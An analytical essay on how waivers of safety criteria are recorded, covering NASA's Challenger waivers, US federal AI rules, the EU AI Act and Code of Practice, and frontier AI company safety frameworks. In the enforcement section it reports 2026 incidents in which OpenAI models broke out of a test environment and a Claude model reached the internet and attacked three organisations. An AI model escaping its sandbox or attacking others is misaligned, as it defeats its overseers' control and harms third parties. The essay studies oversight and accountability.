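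A renewal form can reveal the drift if it shows the latest result beside the original criterion and the number of earlier waivers. A company could also send every third renewal to a higher level, where the approver must either enforce the criterion or change it openly. The Columbia board wanted to take the decision away from the program altogether. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board recommended an independent engineering authority to control all technical requirements and waivers. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told him. Independence helps with schedule pressure but does not prevent drift, since an outside engineer who reads the same file will also see a long run of safe flights.

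Vaughan's idea is easy to misuse in hindsight, when every earlier waiver looks like a step towards the accident. Engineers sometimes learn that a deviation is harmless, and they are then right to relax the requirement. A new test that explains why a part can tolerate the damage is a good reason to do so, but the lack of failures so far is a poor one, especially if failure would be rare even in an unsafe part.

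### Waivers for AI in the US government

The closest counterpart in AI governance applies to the government's own systems. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21. The memorandum defines an AI use as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deploying it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and offer appeals where appropriate. Someone who took no part in the development must review the impact assessment, and whoever accepts the risk must see the reviewer's comments and sign. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system.

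Each agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a specific system. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that complying would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer may not delegate waivers, although the memorandum elsewhere tells agencies to let officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level. The officer must also keep a central list of waivers, certify each one every year and reassess it if conditions change significantly.

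The officer also has 30 days after granting or revoking a waiver to report its scope, justification and supporting evidence to OMB. Agencies must publish a summary that includes the justification, and an agency with no active waivers or determinations must say so publicly. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set 3 April 2026 as the deadline for the first summaries. An agency that keeps systems off its public list must still publish how many of them have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each. In principle, these rules would have prevented what happened with Challenger, because a waiver must be reported beyond the manager who wanted it.

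The memorandum was still in force in late August 2026, when Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office, told agencies that it overrides his own guidance wherever the two differ.

Agencies have published very few waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* surveyed 28 agencies around the April deadline and found that most did not mention waivers in their AI inventories. The Department of Energy was one of the only agencies with a waiver in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. According to the inventory entry, the chief AI officer had waived the independent review and reported this to OMB. However, the department classed the tool as not high-impact, so it needed no waiver.

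The same survey gives reasons to doubt that agencies issued few waivers because they were meeting the requirements. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review and that monitoring was still in progress. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact system had not met all the requirements either. FedScoop reported no waiver for either system. An outsider cannot tell whether someone at those agencies knowingly let the system run or whether the deadline passed without anyone making a decision.

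The wider figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of the government's 2025 data, counts 445 high-impact systems. For 318 of them, the agency did not state whether an independent review had taken place. The tally properly treats these blanks as unanswered, not as a "no". Many of them may be legitimate, because OMB required answers only for fully deployed systems.

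Agencies can relabel a system more easily than they can get a waiver, which limits the use of a demanding waiver procedure. They can decide that a system on OMB's presumed high-impact list is not high-impact, which requires written notice from an appropriate official but no finding about risk. The same tally shows 110 systems in that category. They can also call the system a pilot, which exempts it if the program is small and short and the chief AI officer certifies it. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found both at the Department of Homeland Security. Its border agency downgraded an identity-checking tool without giving a reason and erased the safeguard entries it had already filled in. Its immigration enforcement agency moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its entries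 too. Both decisions may have been sound, but the current inventory no longer contains the evidence.

### The waiver clause for autonomous weapons

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The January 2023 version requires senior officials to review most of these weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. Among other things, the reviewers must confirm that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

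In cases of urgent military need, those officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-in-command, to waive the senior review. The deputy secretary cannot waive the legal review, which checks whether the weapon complies with domestic and international law. A waiver for urgency makes some sense, since soldiers can die because of a delay, but reviewers are also most likely to miss something in urgent cases.

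### Should some limits have no exceptions?

The main argument for waivers is that people who write rules cannot foresee every case. M-25-21 itself recognises that following a requirement can sometimes make people less safe. If an AI system that detects swimmers in distress lacks one required document, someone could drown while it is switched off until the document is ready. Waivers also produce records. Staff who have no lawful way to miss a requirement may miss it anyway and leave no record that they accepted the risk.

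The argument against a power to grant exceptions is that people tend to use it when their judgment is under most strain, with a launch date close and money already spent. It can also leave the rule with no force. Homeland Security's AI policy, in force since September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including its bans on certain uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology: "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He objected that the department's privacy and civil rights offices do not have to check a waiver independently, that the department need not tell Congress or the public about it, and that it need not have an end date. The policy does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide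 policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center thought any competent officer could write a justification that met this requirement.

An absolute limit does not remove the pressure either. The same managers may rewrite the limit or redefine what it covers, as agencies can when they decide that a system is not high-impact. An absolute limit is still better than one that can be waived if rewriting it takes more people and time than signing a waiver, and if the old wording stays on file.

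The disagreement is about whether someone judging one case under pressure will decide better than the people who wrote the rule without that pressure. For most requirements, the person judging the case knows more, and a waiver is reasonable if someone senior enough approves it and it expires soon enough. A waiver is harder to justify when a mistake could kill many people and nobody can estimate the probability well, because the approver then has to rely on a number they have no good way to check. NIST's voluntary guidance that work should stop while catastrophic risks remain unmanaged fits this reasoning.

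The duties that make a waiver visible are even better candidates for limits that nobody may waive. Mulloy could have argued in good faith that the O-rings were safe enough to fly, but a good argument for not telling Moore and Aldrich that he had lifted the constraint is much harder to find. Writing down a reason, notifying someone outside the project and setting an end date take very little effort, and even in an emergency an official can usually do all three within a day.

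## What the EU AI Act requires to be written down

The EU AI Act requires some of this documentation from two groups of providers, meaning companies that market an AI system or model under their own name. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people for credit, must document how they manage risk. Providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, must document the models, and they have further duties for the most capable ones, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk".

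So far only the second group has to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit, policing and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A system put on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that launches a hiring tool for private employers in November 2027 and never redesigns it may never have to write any of the high-risk documents.

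### High-risk systems

Suppose a company wants to start selling a hiring tool in 2028. Before testing, it decides that the tool may wrongly reject no more than 5% of qualified applicants in any age group. In testing, the tool wrongly rejects 8% of qualified applicants over 55. The company sells it anyway, reasoning that employers will review every rejection.

Article 9 requires the provider to run and document a risk management system throughout the product's life. Under Article 9(5), the provider's measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", for each hazard and overall. This wording is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Article 9 does not specify who makes the judgement, define "acceptable" or require a date. The hiring company could therefore conclude that 8%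 is tolerable without recording whether a director or a junior engineer made that decision.

Article 9(8) is more useful to a later reader because it requires the provider to test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the 5% limit has to exist before the test. A company that saw the 8% result and then set its limit at 10% would have broken the rule. But the Act doesn't expressly bar a system from the market for missing the provider's own threshold, so the company can miss its 5% limit and still judge the remaining risk acceptable.

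A provider can accept a residual risk, but it cannot exempt itself from the Act's requirements. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

Article 11 requires the provider to complete technical documentation before sale and then keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include the main design choices and the reasons for them, any trade-offs in the technical solutions chosen to meet the Act's requirements, and all test reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". In the hiring example, the signed report would prove that the tester knew about the 8% on a particular day, but not that the person who approved the sale had read the report. The trade-off clause may not cover the decision to rely on employers to catch mistakes, because that is arguably not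 a technical solution.

Annex IV also requires "a detailed description of the risk management system". It seems better to read this as covering the individual judgements that the provider's procedure produced, though a provider could read it as covering only the procedure. Article 11 requires the documentation to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements, including the one about acceptable residual risk, and a description of the procedure alone cannot demonstrate that anyone judged the 8% acceptable.

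Article 17 also requires a quality management system, set out in written policies and procedures. It must include an "accountability framework" that assigns responsibilities to managers and other staff. If another document names the person who approved the sale, a reader could use this framework to check whether that person was entitled to approve it.

The provider must also sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act, giving the signer's name and function, the place and the date. This is the closest the high-risk rules come to requiring a release signature, but like any general launch approval, it does not show that the signer knew about the 8%. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider also carries out the conformity check itself, without an outside body. Outsiders might never read the file unless an authority asks for it.

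Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical and quality-management documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Because the period runs from launch, a provider that accepts a new risk in the eighth year has to keep that record for only two more years. The article also does not expressly require the provider to keep superseded versions. A provider that updates one document in place, as security teams often do with a risk register, could have a complete and current file that no longer shows what the provider believed at launch.

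Article 12 also requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. These logs record what the system did rather than what people decided about it. For remote biometric identification, for example, a log must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The people who verified the matches may have had no part in the decision to release the system. A log from the hiring tool might likewise show that it ranked an application 212th, but not whether anyone at the company had known about the 8%.

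An investigator can still use logs to test the reasons for accepting a risk. If the hiring company relied on employers to review every rejection, and the tool happens to log which applications employers open, the logs could show that employers hardly ever did so. However, the provider only has to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. An investigator who arrives in the third year could find the company's reasoning but no logs to check it against.

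### Deciding that the rules do not apply

The Act exempts some systems from its high-risk category, much as US agencies can decide that a system is not high-impact. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or doing only preparatory work for a human assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption.

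Under Article 6(4), a provider that uses this exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and give that document to a national authority on request. This is one of the Act's clearest duties to record a human judgement. The date matters most, because an assessment written after the launch does not comply, however good its reasoning.

The provider must also register the system in an EU database. Before July 2026, the Act would have required the entry to briefly summarize the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, but an amendment removed that requirement. The provider still has to state which of the four conditions it relies on. A reader of the database can therefore learn that a company considers its hiring tool a "narrow procedural task", but will have to get the reason from the company or through an authority.

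The shorter entry saves companies little work, since they must write the full assessment anyway. It still helps distinguish a decision from an oversight, because a company that never thought about classification would have no reason to register. A missing entry is harder to interpret, because the company may have overlooked the rule or may have concluded that its product is not on the Annex III list, in which case Article 6(4) does not apply.

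National authorities will have to request most of these assessments, and some governments have been slow to prepare. Member states had to notify the Commission of their single point of contact by August 2025. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### The risk-management standard

A harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could eventually settle some of what Article 9(5) leaves open. Once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard, does not by itself create this presumption.

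The standards bodies had not finished the risk-management standard when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules in November 2025. The amendment of July 2026 requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", so that companies can comply with the Act and older product-safety laws together. If the standards bodies don't deliver the standards it requests, the Commission can write its own common specifications, which carry the same presumption.

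If a provider has no harmonised standard to apply, Annex IV requires it to describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet each requirement. For biometric systems, the provider must also use an outside assessor if neither standards nor common specifications exist. The hiring company would have to explain in its own words how it decides what is acceptable, which could reveal more than a reference to a standard. But every provider would explain this differently, and an authority would have no common benchmark for calling a judgement unreasonable.

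### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document little about their decisions. Under Annex XI, they must document their evaluation criteria and results, any adversarial testing and the model's architecture, but not why they released the model. The reasons for release are covered in the Code of Practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Providers that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

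*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments. The first is to adopt a "Framework", the company's general policy for managing systemic risk. The seventh is to write a "Model Report" for each model and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Ines Haverkamp's release can serve as a test of both documents. It had a filter at 91% instead of 95%, no outside report and no evaluation of monitoring at full traffic.

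Measure 4.1 covers the criteria for accepting risk. For each systemic risk, the company normally defines tiers by what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a known biological agent. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The requirement to assess overall risk is useful here because someone would have to consider Haverkamp's three gaps together.

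The decision must also include a safety margin, which Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out. The margin has to allow for tests that fail to reveal a model's full abilities, improvements made after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. For Haverkamp's release, a company applying the margin could not rely on the test result alone. In that test, 1% of attack prompts got past both safeguards, but monitoring might do worse at full traffic.

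Measure 4.2 allows signatories to proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must hold the model back or restrict it as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

Measure 7.2 contains the nearest equivalent to a decision record. The Model Report must give a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable, including the safety margins, and must describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. Haverkamp's reason for going ahead would fit here, as would her condition that the model be withdrawn if the filter fell below 90%. Joan Brody's dissent might not appear, because the measure does not mention internal objections. The measure also doesn't require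 rejected options, the approver's name or an expiry date.

The other two gaps would be harder to see. Measure 7.4 requires "any available reports" from the outside evaluators, which doesn't cover a report that has not arrived. Measure 7.3 requires all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, but an evaluation that nobody ran has no results. A company could supply all these reports and results without mentioning either gap. Measure 7.3 also requires an account of the safeguards' limitations. An honest account should reveal the missing monitoring test, but only if its author knew the test was missing.

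Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who supervises risk management (the Code's word is "oversight"), who owns the risks, who monitors the work and who checks that it is adequate. In the arrangement that the Code treats as sufficient, the risk owners are executives who also run the business that creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, so they have an interest in launching, much like NASA's shuttle managers. But an executive outside the business line monitors them, and a board committee or similar body supervises. The Code does not specify which of these people determines that the risk is acceptable.

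### Dates, updates and the three-week delay

The AI Office must normally have access to the Model Report by the time the company places the model on the market. This makes the report unusually good evidence of when the company recorded its reasons, because once the regulator has a copy, the company cannot quietly rewrite them after something goes wrong. The provider of a high-risk system, by contrast, can keep its documents to itself until somebody asks for them.

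Measure 7.7 allows the company to deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The company must still, without delay, send an interim report that includes its reasons for proceeding, but much of the evidence, including the test results, can arrive three weeks late. For a release on 12 March 2026, the full report could come at the beginning of April, by which time Paul Tran would be due to have tested the retrained filter. If the full report relied on the new result, a reader could compare it with the interim report and see that Haverkamp did not have that result when she decided.

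Under Measure 7.6, companies must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a marked change in what the model can do. If the company is changing the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". Companies must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, for instance if the model's abilities have not changed. Each update includes a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. These rules come close to combining a fixed review date with a requirement that new facts lead to a new decision, but no acceptance expires if the company does nothing.

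After a serious incident, the company must produce further documents. For a serious cybersecurity breach, its first report is due within five days of learning that its model was involved, and must describe the chain of events. A later root-cause analysis covers the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. The company doesn't have to state in either document whether someone had known about the weakness beforehand and accepted it. An investigator could read an excellent technical account of how an attacker got past the filter and still not know about Haverkamp's decision.

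### How an exception would appear

The Code has no clause that lets a company proceed with a risk it has found unacceptable, so Haverkamp could not file Decision 41, her decision to release with an underperforming filter, as a waiver. She would have to record it in one of three other forms.

The company might report that the risk is acceptable because monitoring makes up for the weaker filter. The Code permits this justification, and it may be true. The report should then include the 91% as an evaluation result, but the company need not list the 95% it had required alongside it. The Framework need only describe the company's measures at a high level, so the 95% may appear only in an internal release policy that the AI Office has never seen, and an official could read the report without noticing that anything was missing.

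The company might instead change the criterion. If the 95% figure is in the Framework, Measure 1.3 requires a changelog with the date of the change, the reason and a new version number. The company must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of approving it. If the company lowered the figure to 90% on Monday 9 March, three days after Tran sent the result, the AI Office might not see the change until 16 March, four days after the release. The changelog would still make the sequence easy to reconstruct. These requirements protect against quiet rewording better than anything in the high-risk rules, but they do not cover policies below the Framework.

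The remaining form is non-adherence. The company must assess the Framework and its own compliance with it at least once every 12 months after the model goes on the market, and sooner if there are grounds to doubt either. The assessment must include "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". This is the closest any clause in the Code or the high-risk rules comes to requiring a company to record whether a gap was deliberate. The reason could be "The head of safety accepted the shortfall on 10 March" or "Nobody compared the result with the Framework", and either would show whether the gap was deliberate if the evidence supported it.

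The clause has weaknesses too. Whoever writes the assessment may do so almost a year after the release, already knowing whether the gap did any harm. The company must give the AI Office its Framework, but the Code does not automatically require it to hand over the assessment. A company can also list only the failures it has found, so if nobody notices the missing monitoring test in March or at the annual assessment, the list will omit that failure but still look complete.

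A company that can choose will probably prefer the finding of acceptability, because then it doesn't have to admit departing from any rule. That choice isn't necessarily dishonest, but it hides the unmet criterion from readers who would want to know about it.

The argument for leaving out a waiver clause is that a law against unacceptable risk would mean little if companies could waive it. But without such a clause, companies have no official place to record an exception. The Code could address both concerns by keeping its ban and adding a small requirement that the Model Report list every safety criterion the company set for the release but did not meet, along with the reason for finding the risk acceptable anyway.

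### The two regimes against the six histories

The table compares what the two sets of rules would leave behind for each of the six possible histories of an unmet criterion.

| What happened | High-risk rules | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accepted the gap in writing | The file should contain a finding that the risk is acceptable, but needs no name or reason for accepting this gap | The Model Report gives reasons and explains how the company decided, but may not mention the gap |
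| Someone accepted it without writing it down | A signed test report, followed by a general declaration of conformity | The company has failed to keep track of a key decision, but can write an account later |
| Staff knew and the decision-maker did not | The test report names the people who knew; nothing shows who read it | The results are in the report; nothing shows who read them before the release |
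| Nobody noticed | The threshold and the result may both be on file with no comment | The annual assessment may find it |
| Someone wrongly believed the criterion was met | Test logs allow a recheck | Results and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation allow a recheck |
| Someone changed the criterion | The threshold must predate the test, but the provider need not expressly keep the old wording | The changelog shows it, if the criterion was in the Framework |

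Both regimes are most useful for identifying mistaken passes, because they require enough raw test material for a second reader to repeat the comparison. They are least useful when the explanation depends on what one person knew or intended. Suppose the hiring company's file contains the signed 8% report and a declaration of conformity from the head of product. She may have read the report and decided to go ahead, or her staff may never have shown it to her. The file is consistent with either explanation and appears to meet the Act's documentation rules. One more line, in which the person approving the sale lists the missed thresholds, would distinguish the two.

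### Decisions that a company may compile later

The Code directly addresses human decisions only in Measure 10.1, which requires signatories to keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can prove to the AI Office that they followed the Code. They need not keep this information in one place, and may compile it when the AI Office asks.

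Suppose the AI Office asks in 2028 about the March 2026 release. A company lawyer might send Haverkamp's signed record, Tran's e-mail and her reply, all with their original dates. Or the lawyer might write a new summary that says, "The head of safety considered the filter's performance and accepted it before release." Either could pass as a compilation, but the summary proves very little, because its only reliable date is in 2028 and its author knew why the AI Office was asking.

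The lawyer could read Tran's e-mail and Haverkamp's reply and sincerely infer a decision that the messages do not prove. A summary can also omit important evidence, such as an unanswered message asking whether anybody had checked the monitoring, because it would look out of place in a list of key decisions.

The measure requires a company to keep track of its decisions as it makes them. The permission to compile concerns only where the company keeps that information. If the lawyer finds nothing from 2026 and reconstructs the decision from interviews, the company has broken its commitment even if her account is accurate. Information about a decision can be lost if it isn't recorded at the time, a danger the drafters recognized in the case of serious incidents. Samwald and colleagues warn that information about the lead-up to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the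 time a company learns of the incident, and they conclude that companies must document it beforehand.

Allowing compilation can also be reasonably defended, because scattered originals are often better evidence than a tidy central file. People wrote them for some other purpose and had no reason to impress a regulator, whereas a duty to copy everything into one register could produce shorter and more cautious entries. But this defence only works if the originals survive and the AI Office gets them. The Code requires companies to keep documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. That requirement comes after the list of technical documents and before the paragraph on key decisions, so a company could argue that it does not cover e-mails about a release.

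The AI Office can protect itself by asking for the original document behind every entry. The July 2026 amendment gives it stronger powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions. The Office can copy records during an inspection, question staff on the spot and order the company to retain documents. Questioning staff is especially useful when someone accepted a risk without writing the decision down.

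### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale. The Office can also fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches. It began by requesting documents. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and reducing those risks.

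In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents both companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient and asked for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

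By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The last question is the most useful here, because a company cannot explain how its risk assessment changed without describing the earlier version. The AI Office can then check whether that version mentioned that a model might get out. If it did, someone had seen the risk, and the next step is to find out who decided to run the tests anyway.

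Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. After four months of enforcement, there is therefore still no public ruling on what a company must have written down.

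Outside groups doubt that questions are enough. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other organisations argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. Such verification would detect a false test score more easily than a false account of who had decided what.

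The summer incidents also raise the question of which decisions the Act covers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether it applies to models that escape from a test environment. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts had questioned that interpretation in October. The Code is broader because its signatories promise to assess risks throughout development and to continue only if those risks are acceptable. If the exemption covers the incidents, a signatory could have promised to document a decision to test an agent in an environment it might escape from, even though the Act does not require anyone to record that decision.

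## Exceptions in company safety frameworks

The EU's Code of Practice largely leaves companies to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Many of these criteria appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link the capabilities of a developer's most advanced models to the safeguards they require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI.

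A company can release a model without meeting a criterion in its safety framework and still comply with the framework. An executive may judge the remaining risk worth taking, the criterion may depend on what rivals do, or the company may change the criterion before the release. Someone reading the records later has to look for different evidence in each case.

### Leaving the decision to executives

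OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is unusually clear about who accepts the risk. A staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can accept or reject the recommendation, makes the final decision, and accepts any residual risk. The board may reverse that decision.

If he did overrule the group, its recommendation would show that people had seen the gap. His decision would show that he had accepted the gap, if he answered the group's concerns and did not simply approve the launch. A rejected recommendation would be as useful to an investigator as Joan Brody's written dissent, but outsiders would learn of the recommendation only if the company or someone involved disclosed it.

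OpenAI has since added steps that should leave more evidence. Under its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, it documents why it finds a model's residual risk acceptable. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and then to release. If reviewers find a gap before staff start using the model, their finding should be on file when the company considers releasing the model. Someone would then have to repair the gap, accept it or leave a known problem unaddressed.

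Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. A model that reaches one goes on general release only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. A September 2025 revision extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. Because the criterion is the approval itself, the file for such a release might not show that the model missed a percentage threshold, and a reader would have to check whether the safety case mentioned the weakness.

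Meta's February 2025 framework sorted models into risk tiers. Meta could not release a model in the "high" tier until safeguards reduced its risk to "moderate". A manager who wanted to go ahead would need only a new assessment that put the model in the "moderate" tier, not an exception. The earlier assessment would then be the most important document in the file.

### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

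Anthropic has published a more detailed procedure in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. This still seems to be the current version, since Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found nothing dated later than August on the company's policy page in mid-November.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. For each main threat, such as chemical and biological weapons, the report describes the company's safeguards and the remaining risk. It also discusses whether the models have crossed the relevant capability thresholds and, if so, whether the safeguards meet the standards Anthropic recommends for the industry. The report must include a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and if so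 why.

The first determination, in Anthropic's February 2026 report, was two sentences long. The company believed that risks were low for each main threat, although it found it hard to analyse how much its work was speeding up other developers. It concluded that its development and deployment so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. A separate section described these activities, which included safety research, advice to policymakers and discounts for nonprofits.

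This determination covered all of Anthropic's models at once, so it does little to show whether anyone had accepted a particular missing safeguard. To find that out, a reader would have to search the chapter on the relevant threat.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, approve each report. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and make the final decision on any resulting development or deployment plans. Before they decide, Anthropic asks its staff to look for gaps and weak methods in the draft, and the two approvers receive this feedback. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

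At NASA, by contrast, Jesse Moore never learned that Lawrence Mulloy had waived the launch constraint on Challenger. If an Anthropic employee pointed out a gap in writing, the feedback would be good evidence that both approvers knew of the gap. The board and the trust would receive the same warning, but they normally begin supervising only after the decision. The officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, so the role is less independent than an outside assessor's.

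### Reporting deviations afterwards

The closest thing to a waiver in Anthropic's policy applies to safeguards that a Risk Report has already described. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It also says it should try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk.

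This clause does not require anyone to approve a deviation in advance, or the company to state whether it was intended. If one manager switches off a safeguard to save money and another safeguard fails without anyone noticing, both could appear in the report as deviations. The next Risk Report must discuss what each noteworthy deviation meant for overall risk. That is useful, but a reader would learn more from a sentence on who knew about the deviation and when.

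Readers may also wait about seven months to learn of a deviation. A Risk Report can describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. A deviation that began the day after the first report's cut-off might therefore not be disclosed until the second.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had not covered its human-feedback platforms for eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. That would help explain how the company could overlook the gap for so long, but an investigator would still want to know who applied the setting and what they understood about its effects.

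### Criteria that depend on rivals

Some companies also consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other developers' comparable models already pose. The argument is that withholding a model protects nobody if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly allows for exceptions. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. A company that followed these steps would leave strong evidence that it accepted the risk deliberately, because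 it would have publicly acknowledged lowering a requirement.

Google DeepMind was vaguer in its February 2025 framework, warning that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If it had then released a model without following a protocol, a reader would have needed another document to tell whether it was relying on this warning or had missed the protocol. Meta compared its models with others when applying its thresholds, by asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival's model already enabled the attack, Meta might place its own model below the threshold, and the file would contain no unmet criterion to explain.

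Anthropic has changed its approach most visibly. In its first policy, from 2023, it promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under that policy, it could loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In version 2, from October 2024, it retained the promise, saying it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks at acceptable levels.

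But a footnote in version 2 made the exception much broader. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Using the footnote would therefore have required a decision, and approaching the government would probably have left letters or meeting notes that an investigator could date.

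Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still commits unconditionally to maintaining its existing safeguards against known types of chemical and biological weapon. Under version 2 it had also committed to protecting more capable models against theft by states, roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, but Anthropic now only recommends this. If it released such a model without that protection, it would leave a criterion unmet under version 2 but not under version 3.

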